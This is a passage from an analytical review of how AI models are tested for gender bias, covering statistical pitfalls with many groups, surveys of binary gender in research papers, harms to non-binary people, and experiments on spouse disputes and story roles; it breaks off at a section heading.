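Population shares make most sense as a standard when an output is supposed to describe the real world. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 patient cases invented by two models against published US statistics on who gets each of 18 diseases. Equal shares would be a poor standard there, because a medical student who learned from cases split equally between groups would get a false idea of who is at risk. The argument for population shares is weaker for novels and advertisements, which aren't meant to show how common each group is, and in occupations the real shares partly reflect past exclusion.

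A population target is also hard to check for a small group. A model that follows a 1% target exactly will still produce no non-binary people in 37% of batches of 100 pictures. With batches of about 300, that figure falls to 5%. Finding none in 100 pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model misses a 1% target, but overwhelming evidence that it misses a target of one third.

A target of equal shares requires no census data, but it depends on how the researcher draws the categories. If the categories are men, women and non-binary people, each gets a third. If the researcher splits the non-binary category in two, the two new categories together get half of the target, although the population has not changed.

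Giving groups equal shares is much easier to defend for a benchmark's questions than for a model's answers. WinoBias weights each of its 40 occupations equally, at 2.5%, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that this distribution has a KL divergence of 0.16 from the US workforce. In their view, the mismatch limits what researchers can infer from the benchmark about everyday use, but it is also why they can compare occupations cleanly. Similarly, a researcher can devote a third of the prompts to non-binary people without implying that they are a third of the population.

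No fixed target for representation suits every prompt. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of a request for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. This was a men's tournament, so a metric should not penalise a model for showing no women. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) accounts for this in its benchmark, which uses prompts such as "farmer" to test for too little diversity and prompts such as "actress" to test whether a model adds diversity that contradicts the request.

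The remaining option is to require that groups be portrayed equally well, regardless of how often each appears. Shieh and colleagues measured this with prompts containing a powerful and a less powerful character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Their subordination ratio is a group's share of the less powerful roles divided by its share of the powerful ones, so a ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal, whether they are 50% or 1%. For white female characters in stories about school, the median ratio was 0.25, so they were four times as common among the star students as among the struggling ones.

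Equal portrayal regardless of group size seems the most defensible general requirement, since a person's claim to a fair portrayal does not depend on how many similar people there are. But it is still necessary to count how often each group appears. Non-binary characters of all races tended to appear in subordinate roles, yet for most of these groups the result was not significant because the models produced so few of them. Equal portrayal also allows every group to be portrayed equally badly. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes replacing equality with sufficiency, which requires that each group's treatment be good enough.

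### Why more groups produce larger gaps by chance

Suppose a model answers correctly 50% of the time for every group, and a benchmark tests it with 100 prompts per group. Each group's result has a standard error of 5 points, so the observed scores will differ even though the model treats every group the same. With more groups, one is more likely to score unusually high and another unusually low.

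| Groups | Expected gap between highest and lowest | Prompts per group for an expected gap of 5.6 | Total prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 225 | 675 |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 425 | 2,125 |

If a research team added a non-binary condition to a two-gender benchmark and kept reporting the range, an unchanged model could appear more biased. The pairwise average avoids this problem because its expected value stays at 5.6 points for any number of groups, though that is still not zero.

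Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six summary metrics, including the range and the variance (the square of the standard deviation). All six overstated the true differences between groups. For the variance, with k − 1 instead of k in the denominator, they could calculate by how much:

Expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

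Their correction subtracts the last term. If three groups of 100 score 58%, 50% and 45%, the observed variance is 43. The average squared standard error is 24.7, so chance alone would be expected to produce more than half of that variance. Subtracting 24.7 leaves 18.3 and lowers the standard deviation from 6.6 points to 4.3.

Researchers often estimate a margin of error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data and recalculating the result. Each new sample adds its own sampling noise, so to get a margin of error for the corrected figure, Lum and colleagues subtract nearly twice as much, which they call a double correction. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups that all had the same true performance. Intervals meant to contain the true variance 95% of the time never did so with no correction or a single one, but did so more than 99% of the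 time with the double correction. On real census data, the uncorrected method showed clear differences between age groups and between races in how often an income classifier recognised high earners, but the double-corrected intervals included zero.

The correction is most useful with dozens of groups. A variance calculated from three scores is very imprecise, and Lum and colleagues accept that with a few large groups researchers can simply look at each result. For men, women and non-binary people, a reader learns more from the three gaps between groups, with margins of error, than from one corrected variance. The researcher must still allow for the number of comparisons. If each of the three comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 12%. With five groups and ten comparisons, it is about 29%. Requiring p < 0.017 for each of the three comparisons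 keeps the overall risk below 5%.

Small groups raise the opposite worry, that a test will miss real unfairness. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme a result must be to count as evidence. If half of all people receive a negative decision, at least nine people in a group of 10 must receive one for the group's disadvantage to be statistically significant. If 90% of all people receive one, a group in which everyone is rejected must have at least 35 members to reach significance. These limits apply to records of real people, whose number is fixed. In a substitution test, a benchmark designer can usually avoid a small group by writing more prompts about non-binary people.

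### More conditions and less reference data

Adding genders increases the number of combinations to test faster in scenes with two characters than in scenes with one, because k genders make k² combinations of actor and partner. Two genders give four combinations, three give nine and five give 25, and testing both orders of naming doubles each figure. If a researcher divides 1,200 responses among nine combinations instead of four, each combination has about 133 responses instead of 300, and its margin of error grows by about half.

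The formula for actor and partner effects grows in the same way. With three genders it has nine unknowns: the overall average, two for the actor's gender, two for the partner's and four for interactions between them. A researcher who assumed no interactions could test five well-chosen combinations instead of nine, but would not be able to tell whether a model treats, say, two non-binary characters differently from what the separate effects predict.

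Adding race or age multiplies the number of groups again. *FairT2I* (2025) generated reference pictures for 18 ethnic labels and three genders, which makes 54 groups and, at 30 pictures each, 1,620 pictures of one person each. Covering ordered pairs of people in the same way would require 2,916 combinations and 87,480 pictures. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation* cites a case with 27 attributes and more than 7 billion possible groups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) avoids estimating every group separately by searching for the one with the largest discrepancy. These numbers are a good reason not to test every combination of identities, but a weak reason to leave out a third gender, which takes a one-person test from two conditions to three.

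More funding cannot always fix a shortage of data about real people. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models* set out to include genders beyond male and female, but only 0.025% of the politicians in its data were non-binary, too few for most of the planned analysis. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision model to label 5,675,715 people in generated pictures, and only 332 were labelled "nonbinary". That count is hard to interpret because nobody can reliably tell from a picture whether a person is non-binary. It may reflect what the image generators produced or how often the labelling model assigns that label.

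Researchers often drop small groups from the analysis, which Lum and colleagues warn can further marginalise the people in them. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) recommends reporting results for the most detailed groups possible, with error bars, alongside results for larger groups. It also advises extreme caution about moving people into another category to avoid small groups, since a non-binary person could be assigned the wrong gender.

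Some studies collect data that go beyond a male-female comparison but exclude them from the analysis. *Gender Representation of Health Care Professionals in Large Language Model–Generated Stories* collected 6,000 stories about doctors, surgeons and nurses and excluded 91 because they had no definable pronoun. Some of these avoided pronouns, and others used "they/them". Excluding 1.5% of the stories hardly affects the main results, such as GPT-4's use of "she/her" for 84% of doctors. But the "they/them" stories were the only ones that might have contained a non-binary professional, and they could have been counted separately without collecting new data.

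## Surveys of published studies and of non-binary people

Since 2019, at least six research teams have counted how many published studies treat gender as binary. Their results range from 82% to 94%. The figures are easy to misquote because each team started with a different pool of papers and asked a slightly different question.

### Counts of papers up to about 2022

In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) drew a random sample of about 150 papers that mention "gender" from the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language technology. Many of these papers discuss only grammatical gender, such as masculine and feminine nouns. For papers that deal with social gender, meaning the roles, traits and identities that people associate with gender, Cao and Daumé checked whether each paper treats it as binary, openly or by implication. Of the 84 papers they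 could classify this way, 78 (92.8%) did. Only two of 56 papers on English considered singular "they" or a neopronoun such as "xe".

Cao and Daumé also report that 5.6% of papers on coreference resolution include non-binary identities. They answered this question for only 18 papers, so 5.6% is a single paper, and applying the percentage to the whole sample of 150 would wrongly suggest eight. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for this share reaches up to 27%. The figure for all 84 papers is more reliable, with an interval of about 85% to 97% for the share that assume two genders.

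Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research*, surveyed only papers about gender bias, so their counts are more informative about benchmarks. They collected 126 papers in mid-2020 from the bibliographies of earlier work. In September 2021 they searched databases for newer papers and took a random sample of 50. Of the 126 older papers, 118 (94%) considered only men and women. Seven of the other eight contained too little about gender to classify, and the eighth was Cao and Daumé's paper.

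Of the 50 newer papers, 41 (82%) considered only men and women. The other nine allowed for more genders in theory, but more than half had difficulty doing so in practice, for example because their data contained few non-binary people. The drop from 94% to 82% is larger than chance would usually produce, but the older and newer papers came from different kinds of search, which may explain part of it.

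Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, reviewed 304 papers available before June 2021. They conclude that most research treats gender as binary, and they list this first among the field's four core limitations. They also found 83 papers on the topic at language-technology venues in 2019 and 107 in 2020, growth fast enough that a count can soon be out of date.

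Research on search engines and recommender systems shows a similar pattern. Pinney, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Much Ado About Gender*, coded 598 papers from 2017 to 2021 that mention gender-related words, but only 73 used gender as a variable. Of those 73, 62 (85%) divided people into men and women without acknowledging any other gender. Of the other eleven, six added a category such as "unisex", and four discussed the limits of a binary variable but used one anyway. *Much Ado About Gender* does not account for the eleventh. None of the 73 had a category that affirmed non-binary identities.

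In 53 of these papers, people reported their own gender. This is generally better than guessing, but a form with only two options still makes a non-binary person choose a wrong answer. Only 24 of the 73 papers were about bias or fairness. Many of the others used gender to describe study participants or to personalise recommendations, so the 85% applies to the research field as a whole, not just its bias tests.

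### Newer counts

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) surveys 189 papers on bias in AI systems, collected in January 2025 from four major publication venues and going back to 2014. Of the 151 papers that discussed gender, 138 (91%) considered only two genders.

Two surveys of narrower fields found slightly lower shares. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reports that 86% of 107 papers on speech technology used a binary definition of gender. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that 30 of 36 papers on image generators did not look beyond two genders.

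| Survey | Papers counted | Period | Share that treat gender as binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Daumé | 84 on language technology that deal with social gender | Up to 2019 | 93% |
| Devinney and colleagues | 126 on gender bias in language technology | Up to mid-2020 | 94% |
| Devinney and colleagues | 50 on gender bias in language technology | 2020–2021 | 82% |
| Pinney and colleagues | 73 on search and recommendation with a gender variable | 2017–2021 | 85% |
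| *Beyond the binary* | 107 on speech technology | Ten years | 86% |
| *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* | 36 on image generators | Up to 2024 | 83% |
| Ghosh and Wilson | 151 on gender bias in AI | 2014–January 2025 | 91% |

The table does not show whether practice is improving. The surveys cover different fields, and Ghosh and Wilson's 91% combines ten years of papers, so it could hide a recent change. *Beyond the binary* separates the years and reports that the share of speech papers with a non-binary definition began to rise in 2023, although binary definitions still dominated that year.

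Authors seem to have become more willing to admit that they consider only two genders. Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of the older papers, and a third of the newer ones, acknowledged that gender is not binary but did not change their methods to match. In Ghosh and Wilson's sample, 114 of the 151 papers on gender (75%) considered only two genders and named this as a limitation. The difference between the two surveys is large, though their samples are not directly comparable.

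These surveys also do not show how often benchmarks leave out same-gender pairs. Cao and Daumé, Devinney and colleagues, Pinney and colleagues, and Ghosh and Wilson recorded how papers define or categorise gender, but not whether tests with two people include two men or two women.

### Recent papers and company reports

A few papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice, but they are not a sample and cannot show how common each approach is. Some use two genders and explain why. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the study of German, cites "current methodological constraints" and acknowledges that its approach contributes to the exclusion of non-binary people. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) attributes its use of two genders to the software that labels the people in generated pictures. It compares several of these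 tools and reports their accuracy for men, for women and overall. One tool, FairFace, labelled 98.7% of men and 88.3% of women correctly. The paper gives no accuracy figure for non-binary people, and a tool with only two labels would mislabel all of them.

Other researchers record answers that are neither male nor female but analyze them in a way that hides them. Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten models to imagine who might have written a phrase in a child's style, such as one about a Superman figure. They coded "girl" as 1, "boy" as 0 and "non-binary" as 0.5, and averaged the codes. A model that answers "non-binary" ten times therefore gets the same average as one that answers "girl" five times and "boy" five times.

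The same coding affects their main measure, how far a model departs from stereotypes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.275 on phrases with a masculine stereotype. It could have reached that score by answering "girl" 27.5% of the time, or by answering "non-binary" 55% of the time and "boy" otherwise. The researchers could have distinguished these very different behaviours by reporting the three answers separately.

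*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) included a neutral condition, but its significance tests compared only men with women. The researchers took 1,000 descriptions of people and wrote versions about a man, a woman and a person of unstated gender. Six models then chose from 26 emotions to describe how the person felt. Only four of the 155 test results had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the roughly eight expected by chance alone.

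Herbert and colleagues published the total number of emotion labels for all three versions. GPT-4o mini gave 4,737 labels for women, 4,734 for men and 4,817 for people of unstated gender. The totals for women and men differed by three labels, while the neutral total was at least 80 higher than either. A test of the neutral version would have been easy to add, although the difference is less than 2% and a neutral description is not a description of a non-binary person.

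*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* took more care with the cases it excluded. Its researchers removed 302,829 pictures in which no person had a clearly recognisable gender, then checked some of them for people who might be seen as non-binary. They found blurred or distant figures, faces in shadow, infants and isolated body parts instead. This check cannot establish anyone's gender, but it makes it less likely that the researchers discarded a third group without noticing.

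OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* examines whether the chatbot treats users differently depending on their names. It covers six language models, 66 tasks, four racial and ethnic groups and two genders. The study infers gender from common US names, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. Adding more names would not be enough to include non-binary users, because a name rarely shows that someone is non-binary. The test could instead have users state their gender or pronouns.

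Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performed comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in its tests of areas that include bias. Readers cannot tell from such a comparison which genders the tests covered.

### What non-binary people say about the harms

Sunipa Dev and colleagues, in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. Their answers can show what matters to people whom researchers leave out, which counts of papers cannot show. The team advertised the anonymous, unpaid survey on social media and on mailing lists at universities and other organisations. All but two respondents were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Twelve lived in the United States, and most of the others lived in or came from Canada or Western Europe.

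The respondents tried demonstrations of three language tools, one for finding names in a text, one for coreference resolution and one for translation. The researchers then asked what harms, if any, the tools could cause non-binary people. They avoided giving examples so as not to suggest answers. For each tool, at least 16 of the 19 respondents could think of an undesirable outcome, and they considered the potential harms of translation the most severe.

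Misgendering was a common concern with all three tools. For example, a translation program might use "she" when translating a sentence about a nurse into English from a language with ungendered pronouns. The other main harm in the study is erasure, which means denying or hiding the existence of non-binary people. Respondents pointed out that software might fail to recognise an unusual chosen name as a person's name, or might treat singular "they" as a reference to a group.

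Some of the examples involve allocational harm. A program that screens job applications could reject someone because it does not recognise their name. A search tool that cannot link "xe" to a researcher could undercount that person's citations. Respondents also worried that insurers' software might refuse a claim because a diagnosis did not seem to match the patient's gender, and that automated grading might mark singular "they" as a mistake.

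These concerns do not match what researchers measure. Devinney and colleagues classified how each of the 176 papers on gender bias in their survey defined or measured that bias. Only two papers addressed erasure, while 72 compared how accurately a system performs for men and for women.

The survey was a reasonable way to discover possible harms, but it was small and its respondents were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 19 would have a 14% chance of including no one affected by a problem that one in ten non-binary people experience. The actual sample could miss some problems, such as those specific to Black non-binary people or to people who know little about AI. Dev and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and describe the survey as a first step, intended mainly to test their questions.

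The survey of non-binary people also cannot show how often a system causes harm, because respondents drew partly on their own experience and partly on what they thought could happen. If 16 of 19 people can imagine a bad translation, that does not mean 84% of translations are bad. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many times a system referred to non-binary people and how many of those references were wrong. A count of papers cannot provide this rate either, since a model that nobody has tested for misgendering might misgender people constantly or hardly ever.

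### Tests built with community members

*Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) extends Dev and colleagues' work to image generators. It covers the harms these systems can cause to people who are not cisgender men or women, and how those people would like to be shown. Designers need to know both, because a list of offensive pictures shows what to prevent but not what a good picture of a non-binary person would look like.

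People from the affected groups can also supply the material for a test. Cao and Daumé built GICoref, a coreference dataset of 95 documents written by and about transgender people, including non-binary people. It combines Wikipedia articles about people with non-binary identities, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. "They" accounts for 35% of the pronouns and neopronouns for 18%. Some of the people in the documents change their name or pronouns partway through, which a sentence template with one blank for a pronoun cannot represent. The sources are mostly Western, although Cao and Daumé added people with identities from other cultures, such as hijra in South Asia and muxe in Mexico.

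For WinoQueer, published in 2023, Felkner and colleagues surveyed LGBTQ+ people about the stereotypes and prejudice they face. They turned the answers into pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity of the person described, such as bisexual in one and straight in the other. The benchmark measures which sentence in each pair a language model assigns a higher probability. Respondents therefore helped decide which stereotypes to test, a choice that benchmark designers often make on their own. Like Dev and colleagues' survey, WinoQueer depends on who responds, so it omits any stereotype that no respondent mentioned.

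### The dispute over adding categories

Researchers who think two genders are too few disagree about what to do instead. One approach is to add categories. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), for example, tests language models with binary pronouns, gender-neutral pronouns and neopronouns, and combines several measures of performance into one score. Gadhia and colleagues used two genders in their study of occupations, but call for future benchmarks that do not depend on binary census categories.

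Pinney and colleagues advise researchers who have only binary data to avoid any method that could not handle more than two categories, so that others can repeat the analysis when better data exist. They also warn that "unisex" and "other" do not mean the same as non-binary.

Dev and colleagues describe a single third category for everyone who is neither a man nor a woman as "counter-productive and perceived as harmful". It would, for example, group people who have no gender with people whose gender changes over time. They argue that any fixed set of categories will marginalise someone, so a longer list would not fully solve the problem. Sorting people by pronoun is also difficult. Six of their 19 respondents used more than one set of pronouns, so a dataset that allowed one set per person would describe nearly a third of them incorrectly.

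In an essay for a 2025 workshop on gender bias in language technology, Calado criticizes binary thinking more generally, including the idea that bias is either present or absent. A single bias score can combine stereotypes, insults and underrepresentation, even though these have different effects and may need different remedies. Adding a third gender would not solve that problem if the result were still one number. The same concern applies to GIFI's combined score.

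However, the essay does not argue against longer lists of genders. Calado writes that it does not explicitly consider non-binary identities and that their representation deserves separate work. Calado also does not recommend abandoning the binary. He looks favourably on training data that mix stereotypes, with phrases such as "the pretty doctor", and suggests that dealing with bias may have more to do with "proliferation" than reduction. This is closer to an argument for more variety than one against adding categories.

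The objection to fixed categories is strongest when a researcher has to classify real people. Someone labeling photographs or sorting a website's users has to assign each person a category, and a wrong one misgenders them. In a substitution test, the designer invents the character in the prompt and can state their gender and pronouns. The designer can include an agender character who uses "they", a non-binary character who uses "she" and "they", and a character whose pronouns change, without claiming that these cover everyone. Reporting the results for each character separately avoids treating them as a single third gender.

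Researchers would still have to check that a new category contains the people it is meant to represent. In an earlier study of news articles, Devinney and colleagues created a category for gendered language about neither men nor women. It mostly contained references to mixed groups of men and women, because the articles hardly mentioned non-binary people. The researchers noticed this early and collected a second set of texts that mentioned non-binary people often enough to analyse.

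## Experiments on blame, status and story roles

Some benchmarks ask questions without a correct answer, such as which spouse is right in an argument or which of two characters takes the lead in a story. Researchers can't count errors on these questions. They can only compare a model's answers to different versions of a scene, so their findings depend on which versions they include. Levy and colleagues included same-gender couples and neutral names from the start. Xu and Wang added same-gender pairs when they revised their paper, and Si and colleagues changed the other person's gender in some scenes but left it unspecified in others.

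### Choosing between two spouses

Levy and colleagues wrote 29 short disagreements between married people over matters such as childcare, money, chores and friends. In one, a spouse wants to invite friends over and the other objects that they have no time to host. The model must say which of the two is right. Some models refused to take sides at first, so the researchers reworded the prompt until they got an answer. The results therefore show which side a model takes when pushed to choose, which may differ from what it tells a user who would accept "you both have a point".

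The spouses' names come from three lists of ten: women's names, men's names and neutral names. Either spouse can have a name from any list, which makes nine pairings because the order of the names counts. With 20 pairs of names for each pairing and scenario, each model answered 5,220 prompts. The 13 models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the design covers more combinations than those of the two later studies.

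An answer scores −1 if the model sides with the first-named spouse and +1 if it sides with the second. S(a, b) is the average score when the first name comes from group a and the second from group b. The gap between two groups is

B(a, b) = S(b, a) − S(a, b)

Let a be women and b be men. A model that favours women will tend to choose the second name when the man comes first, which raises S(b, a), and the first name when the woman comes first, which lowers S(a, b). Subtracting S(a, b) from S(b, a) combines the evidence from both orders and cancels any constant preference for one position. A positive B means the model favours women, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the signed gender gap. B can range from −2 to 2, and the share of disputes in which the model sides with group a is 0.5 + B/4.

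| GPT-4o's comparison | B | Disputes in which it sides with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 0.386 | 59.7% |
| Neutral names against men | 0.207 | 55.2% |
| Women against neutral names | 0.324 | 58.1% |
| Average | 0.306 | |

All 13 models sided most often with women, less often with people with neutral names and least often with men. The gap between women and men was widest for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, which sided with the woman in about 82% of disputes. It was narrowest for the largest Llama 2 model, which sided with the woman in about 55%.

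GPT-4o's gap in favour of women varied widely by subject. It was 1.067 for disputes about friends and 0.925 for disputes about raising children, but only 0.060 for money and zero for cooking. The seven scenarios about friends or raising children, out of 29 in total, account for 62% of the overall gap between women and men. Some of the other scenarios are unlikely to reveal a gender bias. In one, a spouse comes home drunk and wants sex, and the other doesn't. A model that always sides with the person who refuses will show no gap there, even if it is biased in other scenarios. GPT-4o's gap over the six scenarios about sex was 0.083.

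Levy and colleagues repeated the test on nine models with 80 new scenarios, which they generated with GPT-4 and checked by hand. The order of the three groups was again the same for every model, but the sizes of the gaps changed a lot. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.306 to 0.572, while that of the smallest Llama 2 model fell from 0.617 to 0.111. The Llama model thus went from looking twice as biased as GPT-4o to looking about a fifth as biased. The direction of the bias therefore seems much more reliable than any ranking of the models. The average also uses absolute values, so it would be above zero by chance even for an unbiased model.

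### What same-gender couples reveal

Levy and colleagues used same-gender couples to check for position effects. They put each pair of names in both orders and expected the scores to average zero. Some models came close, but others chose the first or the second name noticeably more often.

Without this same-gender baseline, a benchmark that uses only one name order can get the direction of a bias wrong. Suppose a model averages +0.3 for two women and +0.3 for two men because it tends to choose the second name. It averages +0.1 when a woman comes before a man and +0.5 when a man comes before a woman. If a benchmark always put the woman first, its +0.1 result would suggest that the model slightly favours husbands. But +0.1 is 0.2 below the baseline, so the model favours wives. Using both orders also gives the correct direction, since B is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

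The baseline also includes any preference for one side of the argument, because each scenario always introduces the same side first, such as the drunk spouse. To separate this preference from a position effect, the researchers would have to write a second version of each scenario that introduces the other spouse first.

This also affects one of the study's more surprising findings. In 16 of the scenarios the couple follows traditional gender roles, and the first-named spouse always has the husband's traditional role, such as insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The other 13 are egalitarian. Most models chose the second name more often in the traditional scenarios than in the egalitarian ones, whether that name was a woman's, a man's or neutral. Levy and colleagues conclude that the models side with the traditionally female role.

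The egalitarian scenarios provide a rough baseline for position, which supports this reading. But in many of the traditional scenarios, the first-named spouse is also the one making demands. A model that favors whoever is resisting a demand would give the same answers without associating either role with a gender. Scenarios in which the spouse in the traditionally female role makes an unreasonable demand would help distinguish these explanations.

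### Neutral names beside men and women

The neutral names, which include Robin, Charlie, Moss and Onyx, come from a magazine's list of non-binary names, but the names alone do not indicate to a model that a person is non-binary. Levy and colleagues asked ten of the models to label every name male or female. All ten labelled the men's and women's names as expected. Nine labelled between six and nine of the ten neutral names male, while GPT-4o labelled three male.

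If models treated each neutral name like a name of the gender they assigned to it, the results for neutral names would follow from the gap between women and men. GPT-4o labelled seven of the neutral names female and three male, so its gap between neutral names and men would be 0.7 × 0.386 = 0.270, and its gap between women and neutral names would be 0.3 × 0.386 = 0.116. The actual gaps were 0.207 and 0.324, so GPT-4o favoured women over neutral names almost three times as strongly as its labels predict. Llama 3 labelled nine of the ten names male, which predicts a gap of only 0.070 between neutral names and men, but the actual gap was 0.431.

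Levy and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the same name differently depending on the other spouse. It might treat Robin as a woman when Robin is married to William and as a man when Robin is married to Emma. GPT-4o's three gaps are consistent with this. If GPT-4o favoured women, men and people with neutral names each by a fixed amount, the gap between women and men would equal the sum of the other two gaps (0.324 + 0.207 = 0.531), but it was 0.386. Each gap comes from a different set of couples, and GPT-4o may treat the neutral names differently from one set to another.

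Models may instead react to how unusual the names Moss and Onyx are, or a small cue may be enough to decide a close dispute, so that a larger one adds little. A researcher could test the first explanation by adding rare men's and women's names. The idea about Robin could be tested by asking the model for each spouse's gender after it has read the whole scenario. Whichever explanation is right, a neutral name is a less stable reference point in a two-person scene than in a one-person scene.

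### Who leads the story and who feels more

GENRES, Xu and Wang's benchmark, has 1,440 prompts, each with a picture and a request for a story about one male and one female character. The pairs fall into four kinds of relationship, based on a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske: people who are close (such as couples, relatives and friends), equal partners (such as bandmates), parties to a paid exchange (such as a lawyer and a client), and people of different rank (such as a manager and an employee). Six models wrote the stories, and Xu and Wang scored both characters on eight metrics, using other language models as judges for part of the scoring on five of them.

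The table gives the main results of the first version of the study, posted in June 2025.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| Warm rather than competent traits in the profile | More for women in five models, more for men in Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Positive tone of the profile | Small gaps in both directions |
| Sentences with the character as grammatical subject | Nearly equal in most models, 0.97 more for men in Gemini |
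| Higher status | Depends on the model and the judge |
| Emotion words | More for women in five models, more for men in Gemini |
| Positive sentences | More for women in four models, equal in two |
| Both strengths and weaknesses | Slightly more often for men |
| Main character | More often women in all six models |

The most consistent result is that women are the main character more often than men. Xu and Wang report this as a correlation between being male and being the main character, using only stories in which the judge could identify a main character. Each of these stories has one man, one woman and one main character, so the correlation equals the share of stories led by men minus the share led by women. With a Mistral model as the judge, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.453, which means women led about 73% of its stories. Across all six models and three judges, the share led by women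 ranges from 55% to 76%.

The judge had to choose as the "main character" whoever did more to resolve the conflict or took the first step towards resolving it, or, in stories about cooperation, whoever contributed more. A model that often casts women as peacemakers would therefore seem to favour female leads. Casting women as peacemakers is a different kind of bias from giving them the most interesting part, and it might be a stereotype.

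Only one character in each story can be the lead, so mixed-gender pairs are enough to show whether a model gives that role more often to men or women. Four models also used roughly 1.5 to 3 more emotion words per story for women than for men, but without same-gender pairs, the other character's gender could account for that difference. A fifth model, Janus-Pro-7B, used emotion words almost equally for both.

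Status was the least stable metric. In GPT-4o's stories, the gap in how often men and women had the higher status was 2.2, 13.1 or 25.3 percentage points, depending on which model judged them. Xu and Wang therefore looked only at stories where at least two-thirds of the evaluations agreed. In those stories, the two smallest models gave men higher status more often, while GPT-4o and Gemini favoured women. All the models also tended to give unequal status to characters who were supposed to be equals. In the revised version, from October 2026, the direction of the gap still varies with the judge, the model and the picture. A single signed gap for status would leave out most of these findings.

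A separate problem is that the first version ranks models by their distance from the six-model average, when the distance that matters is the one from zero. For each metric, Xu and Wang subtracted the average from a model's result and divided by the standard deviation, then added up the absolute values to get the model's total. On warm traits, with the Mistral model as the judge, Gemini had a gap of 3.8 percentage points towards men and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of 7.8 points towards women. The six models averaged 4.7 points towards women, so Gemini was 8.5 points from the average and Qwen only 3.0. Gemini therefore counted as nearly three times as biased as Qwen on this metric, although its gap was half the size. A model with no gap could even be ranked the most biased if the other five shared the same bias. Gemini and GPT-4o had the highest totals, but Gemini's, at least, is high partly because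 its results differ from the other models' results.

### The size of an imbalance and its direction

The first version of GENRES had no same-gender pairs. Xu and Wang listed this as a limitation and proposed adding such pairs in future work. The revised version includes a control experiment with two women or two men, which compares how unequal the characters are within each story.

| Average difference between the two characters | Man and woman | Two women | Two men |
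|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | 0.668 | 0.687 | 0.683 |
| Sentences as grammatical subject | 2.310 | 1.538 | 1.659 |

These are absolute differences, so they show how unequal the characters are but not who has more. The main character scores 1 and the other character 0, so the difference is 1 if a story has an identifiable main character and 0 if it doesn't. The average is therefore the share of stories that have one. That share is about two-thirds for all three kinds of pair, and slightly lower for mixed pairs than for the others, so stories tend to have a main character whether or not the two people differ in gender.

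The control does not undermine the finding that women are more often the lead, because it tests the size of the imbalance and the finding concerns its direction. In 100 stories about a man and a woman, each with a clear lead, the average absolute difference is 1 regardless of how many women lead. The signed gap, men's share of leads minus women's, is zero if women lead 50 of the stories and 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46 if they lead 73. A hundred stories about two women, each with a clear lead, would also have an absolute difference of 1. Same-gender pairs can therefore show that the inequality itself has little to do with gender, but only mixed pairs can show which gender benefits from it.

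Grammatical subjects give the opposite result. Counting how often a character is the subject of a sentence is a rough measure of how active that character is. The difference in these counts between the two characters was about 45% larger in mixed-gender pairs than in the average same-gender pair, but neither men nor women were consistently the subject more often. In the revised version, the signed gap between men and women was close to zero, and it changed sign when the researchers swapped the characters' genders. This reversal means the advantage stayed with the same place in the scene, so it probably comes from something like the character's role or the order of the names.

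Much of the inequality may also be chance. In the first version, each character in the four open models' stories was the subject of about four sentences on average. If each character's count independently followed a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with a mean of four, the two characters in a story would differ by 2.2 sentences on average, even though neither had an advantage. That is close to the 2.310 for mixed pairs and well above the figures for two women or two men.

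Random variation of this kind would affect all three kinds of pair, so it does not explain why mixed pairs have a larger gap, but the counting method might. In a story about a man and a woman, "he" and "she" identify the character, whereas in a story about two women, "she" could refer to either. Software that assigns pronouns to characters would therefore make more mistakes with same-gender pairs, which could make the two characters' totals look more similar than they are. Counting only sentences that name the character would be a simple check, although models may use names more often when both characters share a pronoun.

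The control covers only four open models, whose weights anyone can download, and selected scenarios about equal partners and paid exchanges. It leaves out couples, relatives and friends, as well as people of different rank. In the first version, female characters' profiles were most one-sidedly warm in stories about close relationships, so the control does not test that stereotype where it was strongest. It also omits the first version's closed models, including GPT-4o, the model most likely to make women the lead.

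Absolute differences also cannot separate actor effects from partner effects. The difference between two women is zero whether each gets ten emotion words or two. For the scenarios in the control, Xu and Wang could calculate the necessary averages from their existing stories.

### Blame in relationships and in public

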